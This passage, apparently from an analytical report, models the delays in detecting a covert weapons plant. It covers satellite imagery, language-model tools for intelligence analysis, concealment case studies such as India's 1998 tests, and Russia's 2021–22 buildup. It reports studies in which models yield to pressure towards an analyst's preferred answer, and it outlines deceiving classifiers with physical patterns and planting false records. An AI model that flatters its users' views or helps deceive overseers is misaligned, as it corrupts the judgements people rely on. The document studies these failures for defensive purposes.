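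That is useful for sorting a country's buildings, but the categories are too broad for the defenders. The dataset puts factories and power stations in one category. It also has a category for construction sites, which would be the correct label for the invented site on day 45, but the defenders would learn nothing new from it.

SMART, the American research programme on detecting construction, has the same limitation. Its "industrial" type includes factories, power stations, warehouses and ports, so software could label every industrial site correctly without distinguishing a warehouse from a weapons plant. According to Ramirez and colleagues, predicting the type was not the programme's central test. They hope that language models trained on its labels will produce descriptions such as "this completed building is likely a data center". But only about a quarter of the dataset's observations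 are labelled with a building type, and identifying a building once it is complete would be too late for a warning.

A site's construction phase should be easier to judge than its purpose, but SMART's staff had to stop labelling the finer phases because readily available images did not show them reliably at scale. To check the four broad phases that remained, two groups of people labelled the same 50 sites, and their labels agreed well on average. Early results suggested that software had difficulty identifying even these phases, according to Goldberg and colleagues.

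This evidence is limited to the images that SMART could get for many sites. If the defenders photographed the invented site from several angles every few days, they might be able to follow the foundations, the drains and the first machines, but they could not do the same for 20,000 sites.

### Subtler signs or missing information

Some people expect better models to identify a site's purpose from signs that human analysts overlook, and Al Kibar gives this some support. People who knew to look for the hidden air intakes could see them. *Water supply to the Syrian bombed site*, a paper hosted by the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, points out that images from 2004 already show a large water treatment plant in the desert, with no other users nearby. A model that compared every new building with every known reactor might have suggested in 2005 that the building was a reactor, when human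 analysts still could not identify it.

But people who examined the site after the bombing already knew to check whether it had held a reactor. In 2004, the treatment plant would also have been consistent with a military base or a planned town. A model that flagged a possible reactor at every such site would have produced many false alarms.

The opposing view is that the information is often missing from the image. A result from information theory, the data processing inequality, makes this precise:

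I(purpose; software's answer) ≤ I(purpose; image)

Here I measures how much knowing the second item reduces uncertainty about the first, on average. Better software can use more of the information in an image but cannot add any. If a warehouse and a weapons plant produce the same range of images, the right-hand side is zero, and no model can tell them apart from images alone.

Two real kinds of building seldom look exactly alike throughout construction, so the right-hand side is rarely zero at every stage. It was probably large for the silos, but it was small at Al Kibar between the completion of the outer walls and the arrival of the pump station. The photographs that settled what the Al Kibar building was for came from inside it.

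Researchers could test how much images reveal about a facility's purpose by running a replay test, like the one for change detection, on old images of facilities whose purpose is now known. If the software separated weapons plants from similar civilian ones better than chance, at sites not included in its training data, the images would contain real signs of purpose. Poor results would be harder to interpret, because the images might lack those signs or the software might have been trained on too few secret plants.

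AI may help more by choosing what to look for next. Suppose that by day 100, 90% of refrigerated warehouses have received insulated wall panels, compared with 5% of dangerous plants. If the defenders find panels at the invented site, the odds that it is dangerous fall to about 1 to 360, and they can probably close the case. If a thorough search finds none, the odds rise to about 1 to 2. Software that compared many such questions could direct the defenders to check for panels instead of taking another picture of the lorries. They would still have to wait until the panels arrived or somebody found the supplier's records.

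### The delay at the invented site

The time the defenders need to judge the invented site's purpose depends mostly on when the builder does something that distinguishes the site from an ordinary factory. With a usable sharp image every eight days on average, three cases give a reasonable range for that time.

| What settles the purpose | Day of the judgement | Delay after day 45 |
|---|---|---|
| The layout matches a known design | 55 | 10 days |
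| A distinctive part appears on day 120 | 135 | 90 days |
| Evidence from inside the building | 285 | 240 days |

In the quickest case, as with the silos, the defenders wait eight days for an image and spend two comparing it with known plants. In the middle case, the builder installs an unusual waste treatment unit on day 120, a satellite photographs it about day 128, and analysts take a week to rule out other uses. In the slowest case, the purpose can't be determined from the outside. The date for this case assumes that evidence from inside arrives when 95% of the build time has passed, as it did at Al Kibar, but it could arrive after the plant starts operating on day 300.

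Instant analysis would save two days in the quickest case and seven in the middle one. In the slowest case, it would save almost nothing unless it also helped the defenders find a better source. Finding the site early matters more. The defenders can expect about 15 more sharp images of the open structure between the sharp image on day 32 and the completion of the roofs on day 150. If their first sharp image came on day 170, they would have no sharp images of the open structure.

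## Using language models to read sources and draft assessments

The supplier's records that would establish what the invented site is for may already be public, but in a language none of the analysts reads. Language models can help find them. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it translate, summarise and answer questions in ordinary sentences. Analysts can use one at every stage from the first search of foreign newspapers to writing the finished report, which is the last of the eight delays.

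### Translating and sorting public material

Suppose 2,000 public documents a day, including planning notices, job advertisements and local news, mention building work in the invented country. A linguist can skim 200 a day, so the defenders would need ten linguists to keep up. A language model can translate all 2,000 overnight and score each one for relevance to the open cases. If it sends only the top 100 to a linguist, that linguist can skim them in half a day.

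Sorting could also bring the judgement about the site's purpose forward by weeks. In the middle case, a satellite photographs an unusual waste treatment unit on about day 128, and the analysts reach their judgement on day 135. Suppose the unit's manufacturer advertises on day 80 for an engineer to install it near the site. If the software ranks the advertisement in the top 100 and the analysts take ten days to confirm where the job is and rule out other uses for the unit, they reach their judgement on day 90, 45 days earlier. They save no time if the advertisement ranks below the top 100 or the manufacturer never places one.

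There is some evidence that software finds leads that people miss. Fortune (2024) describes a trial, long before the boom in generative AI, in which a Silicon Valley firm searched unclassified data on Chinese fentanyl trafficking. Compared with human analysts working alone, it found twice as many companies and 400% more people engaged in "illegal or suspicious commerce". "Suspicious" could cover a lot, and the extra leads saved time only if enough of them were right.

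A sorting program may also favour the wrong language. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to write English reports from about four million news articles, split equally between Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. In the short reports, every team that searched all four languages cited more articles in English than in any other language. The English articles may have been more useful, but defenders looking for a local job advertisement could guard against a possible bias towards English by reserving part of the top 100 for local-language documents.

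### Finding places, dates and related reports

The software next picks out the places, dates, organisations and people in each document, so that analysts can link the document to a site. *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) describes a German tool called deepCOM that marks these details in colour and maps the places. German analysts still do some of this labelling by hand. The tool is mostly accurate but sometimes misclassifies rare names, which could be a problem when a document mentions a small foreign supplier.

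Copying a detail from a source is easier than interpreting it. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), a test for models that analyse hacking, scores the two tasks separately. Models must copy technical clues from an article and match the attackers' behaviour to a standard catalogue. For a construction site, the equivalent would be copying a transformer's capacity and then working out what kind of plant needs one that size.

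Dates need interpretation too. A newspaper might report on day 90 that the builder received a permit "last spring", before work began. The University of Virginia's *Testing Time*, which covers 13 models, concludes that they have difficulty reasoning about the timing and order of events. It adds that AI is developing rapidly, so newer models may do better. An analyst can check the dates by putting each one on a timeline beside the sentence it came from, which takes half an hour for 30 dates at a minute each.

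To find related reports, older search programs count matching words. Newer ones turn the question and every stored passage into lists of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common measure is

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

where a and b are the two lists. If the question's list is (3, 4), a passage with the list (4, 3) scores 0.96 and one with (4, −3) scores zero. Real lists contain hundreds or thousands of numbers. The program gives the highest-scoring passages to a language model, which writes an answer with references. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, and as Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, it lets a model draw on documents that are not public.

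With a tool like deepCOM, analysts no longer have to guess the right keywords. In an example from Nitzl and colleagues, deepCOM found the same Syrian airfield under two different spellings.

A search can also return reports that an agency has withdrawn. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that its director had ordered 19 reports from the past decade retracted or substantively revised, after a presidential advisory board concluded that they had failed to meet analytic standards. If the old versions stay in the search index, a model can keep using them in new drafts. An agency can delete them in minutes but could need days to find every draft that already relies on them.

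### Describing images and suggesting explanations

Some language models accept images as well as text. One part of the program converts the image into numbers in the same form as those the model uses for words, and the model then writes its answer as usual. Ramirez and colleagues used SMART's labels to build a training set called SMART-HC-VQA. It has 65,511 questions about the type of construction shown in each satellite image, the phase the work has reached and the site's location. Other questions require comparing two dated images of one site to determine which is earlier or whether the work has entered a new phase.

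The researchers have not reported a final evaluation, and a high score could overstate a model's ability. Of the set's 17,367 phase labels, 11,311 are "active construction", so a model that always gave that answer would be right about 65% of the time. Only 15% are "site preparation", the phase that defenders most need to recognise. The paired questions also come disproportionately from a few sites, because a site with 250 images yields 31,125 pairs and a site with two yields one. A fair test would therefore score each phase separately and use sites not in the training data.

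Written descriptions would save analysts some typing on routine images, but they would rarely be enough to determine what a building is for, because most of the images are only about 50 pixels across, at ten metres per pixel.

Models can also suggest within seconds where somebody took a photograph, using clues such as road markings, plants and building styles. An analyst must then compare the view with satellite images, as the Americans did with the windows and doors at Al Kibar, and that can take hours.

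Analysts can next give a model the evidence and ask for possible explanations. *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?* (2026) tests two ways to do this on ten documents that may reveal a terrorist plot: asking the model for hypotheses directly, or having it follow a set sequence of steps. The paper scores the model on how well it extracts relevant facts and whether its hypotheses match an answer key, using earlier results from untrained people as the baseline. Real analysts work with far more documents and have no answer key.

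At the invented site, a model would help most by suggesting an explanation that nobody had considered. If the analysts don't think of a refrigerated warehouse, they may order ten more images that cannot rule one out. With a usable image every eight days, they would lose 80 days. On day 45, a model could list possible purposes for the site and the signs that would distinguish them, such as insulated wall panels. An analyst might need half a day to cross out the implausible purposes.

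### Drafting the assessment

Suppose that after the analysts judge the site's purpose, their office needs two days to write the report, two to review it and one to clear and send it. The report then goes out on day 60, 140 or 290, depending on the case.

Language models speed up writing. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) cites an early experiment in which university-educated professionals wrote press releases, short reports, analysis plans and emails. Those who used ChatGPT took 40% less time on average, and the quality of their work rose by 18%. At that rate, work that takes two eight-hour days would take about six and a half hours less.

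An intelligence report also has to cite its evidence correctly and leave out nothing important. In the RAGTIME contest, assessors at NIST, the US standards institute, wrote questions that each report should answer, 16 on average, and checked whether the cited articles supported each sentence. In reports of up to 2,000 characters, or roughly 300 words, the system with the most complete reports answered about 23% of the questions with proper support. A different system had the highest share of supported sentences, at 64%.

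Those scores are low partly because the rules were strict. If a sentence cited two articles, each had to support the whole sentence by itself, so a correct sentence that combined facts from both would fail. The word limit also left little room for 16 answers. Even so, the best-sourced system wrote about 12 sentences per report, and on average four of them failed.

Software that checks other software's citations can accept too many of them. An automatic judge based on Llama 3, a model from 2024, rated 93% of the same system's sentences as supported. Lawrie and colleagues used the newer GPT-5 Mini to fill in missing human judgements. In a test on 1,000 examples, people had also accepted about 81% of the sentences it accepted. That is good enough for choosing which citations people should check first, but not for replacing their checks.

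IARPA's *REASON* describes a research programme for software that works like a grammar checker for evidence and reasoning. As an analyst writes, the software suggests evidence missing from the draft and helps show which explanation has the strongest support. IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* illustrates the need with the case of "Curveball", an Iraqi informant. His false claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories helped to justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq, despite evidence against them. IARPA planned independent tests of the software, but its descriptions of the programme give no results.

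### What the services have deployed

The CIA has given the most detailed public account of its plans. In April 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said AI "coworkers" would help to draft key judgements, edit text and compare drafts with the agency's standards, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). He said the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts". The agency had more than 300 AI projects last year, including translation and data processing, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*.

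Ellis also said that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that no person was involved. Neither account gives the report's subject, how long it took or whether it was accurate, so the report could have been a routine summary or a difficult assessment. Semafor also says that the CIA plans to put the assistants in all its analytic platforms within two years, and that Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, was using AI by 2024.

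At an event in January 2025, an NGA official said the agency hoped to use language models to find redundancies and cut costs by $100 million to $200 million a year, according to Poulson's *The next year of AI target analysis*. The official also explained why NGA had begun integrating Maven into its own systems only months before the event, although it had taken over the imagery work in January 2023. One reason was that Maven ran on a network for secret material, while NGA works mostly on a top-secret one. Moving useful software to the right network can therefore take longer than the 300 days needed to build the invented plant.

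Classified networks also limit the choice of model. Anthropic, which supplied Maven Smart System's language model, was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. According to CSIS, the system's users can ask questions about documents they upload and build assistants for particular tasks. The system can also look up the rules for sharing intelligence with allies and help process requests. If the defenders' report had to go to an ally before anyone could act on it, this might save more time than writing the report faster.

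The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic made that supply less certain. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models within six months, and Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have since agreed to provide models on classified networks, but the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, said that connecting a new model to these networks takes a lot of work. Ellis wants the CIA to use several suppliers too. If the defenders lost their only model on day 60, just before the job advertisement appeared, they would need ten linguists again to keep up with the public documents.

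### Failures and the time needed to catch them

American intelligence analysts have to follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets nine standards for their work. For example, they must describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. McMahon (2024), an American intelligence analyst on a fellowship at Harvard's Belfer Center, examined whether AI could meet these standards.

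Suppose a model drafts a report of 60 sentences on the invented site, each with a citation. The times in the table are invented.

| Failure | What the standards require | Check | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A source doesn't exist or doesn't support the sentence | An accurate account of the sources | Open every cited document | 5 hours |
| The wording is too confident | A clear explanation of uncertainty | Work out the odds separately | 1 hour |
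| The model agrees with the analyst's view | Analysis of alternatives | Ask again in neutral and opposing terms | 30 minutes |
| Many offices repeat one model's error | Accurate judgements | Have someone start from the original evidence | 8 hours |

The checks take 14 and a half hours, more than twice the time the software saved on the writing. But reviewers already spend two days on the report, and a draft written by a person needs some of the same checks. If all the checks fit into those two days, the report still goes out most of a day sooner.

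Unjustified confidence is easy to miss because it can come down to a single phrase, and a model can write "almost certainly" as fluently as "very likely". The directive defines "very likely" as a probability of 80% to 95% and "almost certainly" as 95% to 99%. If an image of distinctive equipment raises the odds that the invented site is dangerous to 5 to 1, the probability is 83%, and the report should use "very likely". "Almost certainly" would require odds of at least 19 to 1.

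A model's answer can also depend on how the analyst phrases the question. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 leading models and found that those most likely to reach the right conclusion under neutral conditions were often the most easily swayed by pressure towards a particular answer. An agency that chose its model for accuracy alone might therefore get one that tends to confirm an analyst's suspicions. If the answer changes when the analyst asks for the best case that a site is a warehouse, it should carry little weight in the report.

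An error shared by many offices can make weak evidence look overwhelming. Suppose five offices each have a 10% chance of wrongly calling an ordinary factory a weapons plant, and a 90% chance of recognising a real one. A report from one office that a factory is a weapons plant then has a likelihood ratio of 9. If the offices make their errors independently, five such reports have a combined ratio of 9⁵, or about 59,000. If all five rely on the same answer from the same model, the combined ratio is still 9. A model from another company isn't a fully independent check, because companies train their models on much of the same text, and text planted by the builder could mislead several of them.

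Pfaff warns in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), published in the CIA's journal, that analysts under time pressure may accept a model's text uncritically, and proposes marking what AI contributed to a report. If an agency found an error, the marks would let it find other reports that might contain the same error, though they would not prevent it. *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), in the same journal, suggests that AI could take over much routine summarising if people checked its work, since instant summaries "can also be full of lies".

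### Faster drafting and faster correct judgements

No published experiment seems to have measured how much sooner intelligence analysts reach a correct judgement when they use a language model. The closest is a test of deepCOM by Nitzl and colleagues, one of whom works for the German AI company Aleph Alpha. They randomly assigned 30 participants from a master's programme in intelligence to work with or without the tool's AI features. Everyone had the same 50 news articles about the 2017 sarin attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. About a third of the articles were useful, a third mentioned the attack only in passing, and the rest were distractions that contained the same keywords.

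The participants had 25 minutes to answer questions with sources and five minutes to judge how likely various statements were. Those with the AI features gave better answers, and their probabilities were closer to those of experts. But everyone had the same 30 minutes, so the experiment measured the quality of the answers and not how quickly people reached them. The group without AI might have caught up in another ten minutes or another day. The researchers also describe ambiguous and contradictory information as a limitation of AI in this work, and the defenders at the invented site have a lot of both.

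Research on fact-checking provides better evidence on timing. *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (2025) measured time and accuracy when people judged whether statements were true. People who read a language model's summaries of the evidence were about as accurate as those who read the full evidence, and they worked faster. But they already had the evidence they needed, while the defenders may have to wait until day 80 or day 128 for theirs.

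Quicker work can also be less accurate, as a study in finance shows. In *Generative AI for Analysts*, Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025) studied financial analysts after the data company FactSet launched an AI platform in 2023. Analysts who adopted it used 40% more distinct sources and produced more timely work, but their forecast errors rose by 59%. Xue, Zhang and Zhu attribute this to difficulty in combining a wider mix of information, especially under a heavy workload. These analysts were forecasting company results rather than the purpose of buildings, and the models of 2023 were much weaker than today's, but intelligence analysts who suddenly had many more documents to weigh could have the same difficulty.

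A replay test like the one for joined databases, in which only one of two teams has a language model, could show whether the model helps analysts reach the right judgement about a construction site sooner. Each team's score would be the day it reached that judgement and did not later abandon it. The test could not use Al Kibar, because the model's training data would include accounts of it.

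## Allowing for concealment and deception

In the invented example so far, the builder has made little effort to hide the site. A builder who knows how the defenders work can lengthen most of the eight delays.

| Method | Steps it mainly delays | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Working between satellite passes | imaging | earthworks are still there at the next pass |
| Building underground or under roofs | becoming visible, judging purpose | soil, lorries and power lines stay outside |
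| Imitating ordinary industry | flagging, judging purpose | the imitation has to hold up for months |
| Putting up decoys | first look, judging purpose | a good decoy costs nearly as much as a real building |
| Flooding the system with false cues | imaging, first look | unusual numbers of cues attract attention |
| Planting false public material | joining sources | the false records have to agree with everything else |

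False cues can quickly delay detection. Under the strictest rule in the earlier example, the defenders accept 50 cues a day and can settle 60. If decoys added 20 cues a day that the defenders also accepted, the queue would grow by ten a day. After 60 days, a new cue would wait about ten days longer, and the sharp image of the site would arrive on about day 42 instead of day 32. But the builder would have to clear a lot of extra land to produce that many cues.

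### India's nuclear tests of 1998

None of these methods needs AI. India used several of them in May 1998, when it tested nuclear devices at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert, and American intelligence gave no warning.

American satellites detected preparations for a nuclear test at India's Pokhran site in late 1995. The photographs were "as clear as mud", according to declassified documents published by Burr (2013), but the US ambassador showed some to Indian officials, and India called off the test. The Indians also learned which signs the analysts looked for.

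Three years later, India used that knowledge to hide its preparations for a nuclear test. Clark (2021), in *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test*, writes that crews worked at night and returned heavy equipment to where it had been parked by dawn. Netting hid the shafts. Scientists travelled in small groups under false names and wore military fatigues at the site to look like maintenance staff in satellite images. Even senior ministers did not know of the decision, and diplomats told the Americans that there would be no surprise tests. According to the Associated Press (1998), the CIA's director told lawmakers that India had also chosen a season of frequent sandstorms, which hide the ground from cameras and cover tyre tracks.

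Gaps in satellite coverage would have helped too. Thomson (1998), in *India evaded sypsats?*, used public orbital data to work out when five American spy satellites could observe Pokhran. On 6 May they made 14 passes, which kept the site in view for about three hours in total. The passes were bunched together, leaving one gap of seven hours and another of more than three, whereas even spacing would have left gaps of about an hour and a half. The first explosions, on 11 May, came 1.75 hours after one pass and 2.5 hours before the next. Other satellites, whose orbits were not public, may have filled some of the gaps.

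India failed to hide some of its preparations. Rediff's *Why the CIA failed to detect plans for Pokhran* (1998), a summary of American press reports, says that a satellite recorded bulldozers near the site on 8 May. Shortly after 3 a.m. on 11 May, an analyst saw a photograph showing fences coming down, but experienced officers took nearly five hours to arrive. CBS News' *How Did CIA Miss Nuclear Blasts?* relays a conflicting Washington Post account, in which a satellite recorded clear evidence at midnight, six hours before the explosions, but the responsible analysts were off duty and saw it only afterwards. Thomson's timetable has a camera satellite passing over at about 12:25 a.m. Washington time, which fits the midnight image. The accounts disagree about whether anyone saw the evidence before the explosions, but in both of them the agencies had the photograph by then and assessed it too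 late.

### What the official review found

The CIA's director asked David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, to find out what had gone wrong. Jeremiah's report was still classified when Richelson (2006) published documents on the case in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*, but Jeremiah's recommendations and the transcript of his press conference were public.

At the press conference, Jeremiah blamed India's secrecy and America's own shortcomings about equally. Ten analysts who spent about five days reviewing the evidence afterward could piece together signs that something might be happening. Before the tests, only one analyst regularly covered the subject. There had been activity at Pokhran for years, so that analyst would have had to notice that the last few days were different.

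Expectations made this harder. India's new governing party had promised in its election manifesto to "induct" nuclear weapons, but Jeremiah said American officials had assumed it would behave as a Western party might and not follow through. A CIA paper of 13 April, which Richelson published, suggested that no change in nuclear policy was imminent. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998) adds that the agencies checked the site regularly but not constantly and collected more images than they could examine.

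The review also casts doubt on the popular story that India drew American satellites away from Pokhran. Clark writes that India made preparations for a minor missile test at Chandipur, on the opposite coast, look like those for a larger missile, and that the satellites reportedly watched Chandipur instead. Jeremiah said he would not give that report much credence. If a satellite did photograph Pokhran hours before the explosions, as the press reported, the diversion can't have worked completely.

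India had to hide a few weeks of movement at a place where some activity was normal. The builder of the invented site has a harder task because a crew can't restore a field by morning, even if it parks its excavator where it stood the day before. Working only between passes would also slow construction. The two long gaps on 6 May total about ten hours, so a crew that normally worked around the clock would need about 700 days to finish the 300-day project if it worked only during gaps like these. Even if this secrecy delayed the defenders' report by 300 days, they would have 100 days more warning than if the crew had worked around the clock.

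### Misleading image classifiers

When analysts use automated search, a builder can try to deceive the software as well as the people. Since 2013, researchers have repeatedly shown that small changes to a picture, sometimes too faint for a person to notice, can make a neural network mislabel it with high confidence. Many of these experiments rely on detailed knowledge of the network, and most alter the image file, whereas a builder without access to the defenders' computers has to alter the scene itself.

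Patterns designed to fool image-recognition software also work in some physical tests. Researchers have used stickers to make software misread road signs, and printed patterns on or beside parked cars to make a detector miss the cars from above. But the cameras were much closer than a satellite would be. From orbit, haze, shadows and large pixels would blur a pattern. Even in an image with half-metre pixels, a lorry covers too few of them to show a fine pattern. A pattern designed for one network may also fail against another, and a person looking at the image may find it odd.

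These results are a reason to distrust a single detector that the builder has been able to study, but they don't show that a builder could hide a 20-hectare site for months. A simpler risk is that the software has never been trained on camouflaged sites and misses them even when they carry no special pattern.

### Synthetic images and planted records

Software can also generate a satellite image of something that does not exist. Geist and Blumenthal (2019) explain in *Military Deception* that a generative adversarial network pairs a program that makes fakes with one that tries to identify them, and each improves in response to the other. Geographers have used these networks to make convincing satellite views of imaginary city districts. They have also trained software to recognise the fakes, though a detector may do worse on images from a newer generator.

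Defenders who download images from their own satellites would receive a fake only if someone broke into their systems. Those who rely on public material are more exposed. The builder could publish pictures, job advertisements and a company website that all describe the invented site as a refrigerated warehouse. A language model could write hundreds of such documents in an afternoon. If these pushed the genuine job advertisement out of the 100 documents that reach a linguist each day, the defenders would lose the 45 days it could have saved them.

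A false story also implies events that the defenders can check, such as the arrival of insulated wall panels. The builder must then buy the panels or explain why there are none.

### Does AI help the hider more?

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in his book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI will not give armies a complete view of the battlefield, partly because it also helps those who want to hide. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025) sets out Geist's two main reasons. First, some data will be wrong or planted. Analysts need a theory from outside the data to decide which data to ignore, and if that theory is wrong, more data may not help. Second, many situations could produce the same sensor readings. Extra data rules some of them out, but in the worst case the computing needed to find the right one grows faster than anyone can add computers.

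The hider also knows its own equipment better than the searcher does, so it can test countermeasures in advance. Geist and Blumenthal call a system that plans such deceptions automatically a "fog of war machine". According to Karadeniz (2025), in a review also titled *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, the machine could include faked signals, altered pictures and physical objects designed to trick classifiers. Opinio Juris' *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (2026) discusses who is legally responsible if such a machine leads an enemy to hit civilians by mistake.

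Others expect AI to favour the searcher, or at least the attacker. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts Geist with Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who think the prospect of a rival's superintelligent AI could create opportunities for a disarming strike.

Geist's computing argument is weaker for a construction site than for the mobile missiles and submarines he has in mind, because a factory stays in one place and defenders don't have to track it among many moving objects. Lin also points out that the argument applies to the worst case, and that ordinary cases may be manageable. But Geist's account of ambiguity fits the later steps well. Karadeniz describes Geist's idea of "engineered multistability", in which a state deliberately creates a situation with several reasonable interpretations that nobody can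 quickly confirm or rule out. A weapons plant that looks like a refrigerated warehouse is an example.

The main counterargument is that a deception has to work against every sensor at once. Students of deception call this Jones's lemma, after the British wartime scientist R. V. Jones. A fake building may look real on camera but have no electricity supply, and a fake electricity order may have no customer who pays the bill. The lemma also holds that a deception becomes more believable as the deceiver controls more of the channels. In 1998, for example, India's quiet nuclear test site and its diplomats' assurances supported each other.

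### What hiding does to the delay

The delay formula can account for both arguments. At one false alarm per 1,000 looks, a camera that supplied half a nat per look had a mean delay of 14 looks. If the builder halves the information per look, the mean delay doubles to 28 looks. With an image every ten days, the alarm then comes only after the plant has started operating.

In the lorry example, the builder can halve the information by hiding only about 30% of the extra lorries, because the information depends on the square of their number.

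The defenders might add an independent source, such as delivery records, that supplies a quarter of a nat in the time between images. This adds to the information from the images.

| What the builder hides | Camera | Second source | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 nats | 0.25 nats | 9 looks |
| Half of the camera's information | 0.25 nats | 0.25 nats | 14 looks |
| Half of both | 0.25 nats | 0.125 nats | 18 looks |
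| All of the camera's information | none | 0.25 nats | 28 looks |

The second source cancels the effect of halving the camera's information, and it puts a limit on the delay even if the camera becomes useless. This supports using many sensors, but only if the builder can't defeat several of them with one measure. A roof, for example, defeats both cameras and radar. Delivery records or an engineer's account would be more independent.

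The formula also assumes that the evidence is incomplete but genuine. If falsified records make the plant look more ordinary than a real warehouse, they subtract from the total. The defenders would then do better without that source, but they may not know which source to exclude.

### Why a fast builder might hide well

Geist and Blumenthal explain that armies have used deception less than one might expect because they planned it haphazardly and commanders did not want to divert resources to it. A fast builder could overcome the poor planning by simulating the defenders' satellites and software, comparing thousands of plans and checking that every planted record agreed with the others. It could do this before day 0, so the planning would add nothing to the build time. If machines also replaced much of the workforce, fewer people could reveal the project.

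Even an excellent planner needs to know which signs the defenders look for. India had seen the photographs from 1995, but a builder who has never seen the defenders' evidence has to guess. The defenders can make guessing harder by keeping some sources secret and checking some sites at random. Clark advises treating any source that an opponent knows in detail as a possible channel for deception.

Planning can't remove a project's need for material and energy. To build an underground hall 100 metres long, 50 metres wide and 10 metres high, a crew would have to dig out 50,000 m³ of rock. Broken rock takes up roughly 50% more space, so they would have to move about 75,000 m³, or 5,000 lorry loads of 15 m³. Over 100 days, that is 50 loads a day. A better plan could send the lorries to an existing quarry, where they would look normal, but they would still have to move all the rock.

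Some of these traces appear too late to give a warning. Seismic stations detected India's explosions despite the secrecy, but by then the tests had taken place. Similarly, a plant that uses 50 MW of electricity releases nearly 50 MW of heat, enough to warm a stream flowing at four cubic metres per second by about three degrees. At the invented site, the stream would warm by that much only once the plant was running, on day 300 or later.

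## Testing the chain on Russia's buildup, 2021 to 2022

Russia's military buildup around Ukraine provides real dates for testing the chain, whereas nearly all the dates for the invented site are assumptions. Satellite companies published dated images of the buildup, and American officials later described what they had known and when. The defenders had to see the forces, count them and judge their purpose, and each step took a different length of time.

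### From the first deployment to the invasion

US intelligence first noticed Russia moving large numbers of troops and vehicles towards the border in April 2021, according to The Intercept (2022). Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, thought President Vladimir Putin was considering military action, possibly a limited incursion (Jones, 2026). Jones's US Army War College monograph, *Out of the Shadows*, draws heavily on interviews published by Politico and the Washington Post.

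The crisis then seemed to pass. Taipei Times (2026) recounts that Putin gave a less aggressive speech than expected, and that a day later the Russian army declared its exercises over. Most of the soldiers went back to their bases, but some troops and equipment stayed near the border. American agencies realised that the forces left behind would make the next mobilisation quicker.

In September Russia held Zapad, a large exercise with Belarus. Analysts at the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency noticed that it was bigger than the previous year's exercise and had an unusual mix of forces. They told General Mark Milley, America's most senior military officer, who asked for more detail and then decided that the other agencies should discuss it. By mid-October, President Biden's advisers were telling him that Russia planned to invade from several directions at once.

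The public saw the first pictures on 1 November. Woodruff Swan and McLeary (2021), in *Satellite Images Show New Russian Military Buildup Near Ukraine*, described images taken that day by the company Maxar, which showed tanks, artillery and troops near the Russian town of Yelnya. They wrote that the units had begun moving in late September. On 3 December the US government released a map with a forecast that the force would grow to 175,000 troops.

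Much of the equipment at Yelnya arrived long before the soldiers. According to The Economist's *Ukraine and Russia*, the base began to fill with vehicles in November, but troops were only starting to occupy the tents in late January. Heating inside the tents revealed the troops' presence. By 21 February, three days before Russia invaded, there was a new field hospital near the Russian city of Belgorod and a new deployment less than 20 km from the border, according to RFE/RL's *Satellite Photos Show Bolstering Of Russian Forces And Supplies Around Ukraine*.

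The table takes 27 September 2021 as day 0, since the public evidence gives only "late September" for the start of the autumn movements.

| Event | Date | Day | Days before the invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers tell Biden of a planned invasion | mid-October | about 18 | about 132 |
| First public images of Yelnya | 1 November | 35 | 115 |
| US forecast of 175,000 troops | 3 December | 67 | 83 |
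| Biden says Putin has decided to invade | 18 February | 144 | 6 |
| Invasion | 24 February | 150 | 0 |

Starting the count in April would make the American detection time about 200 days instead of 18. One could argue for April because some of the equipment used in the autumn had been there since the spring, but nobody has shown that Putin had already decided to invade by then. The warning time is 132 days either way, because an earlier start lengthens the build time and the detection time equally.

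### Seeing the forces

Russia did little to hide the deployments, and moving an army leaves many traces. Russians filmed military trains and posted the videos on TikTok. DFRLab, a research group that investigates conflicts using public material, used vehicle markings to link several trains to a brigade moving to Yelnya (*How Russia is placing troops and equipment near the Ukraine border*, 2021). Satellite images of a training area in Crimea showed more equipment on 5 December than on 10 November. DFRLab also found that a camp set up in Crimea in the spring still held a lot of artillery.

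Specialists disagreed about what was new. Woodruff Swan and McLeary named the 1st Guards Tank Army among the units at Yelnya. Experts cited by the Conflict Intelligence Team, a Russian group of open-source investigators, thought the vehicles belonged to the 41st Army, normally based in Siberia. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Military Movements Unlikely Preparing for Imminent Offensive against Ukraine* agreed about the 41st but said it had come in late October from temporary positions near Voronezh, in south-western Russia. On that account, part of the new concentration had moved there from an earlier one.

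The institute concluded that public evidence showed no additional forces moving closer to Ukraine. Ukraine's defence ministry also said on 1 November that it had seen no transfers to the border. The images don't contradict this, because Yelnya is about 260 km from Ukraine. An analyst who watched only the border would have missed a force that could reach it in a few days.

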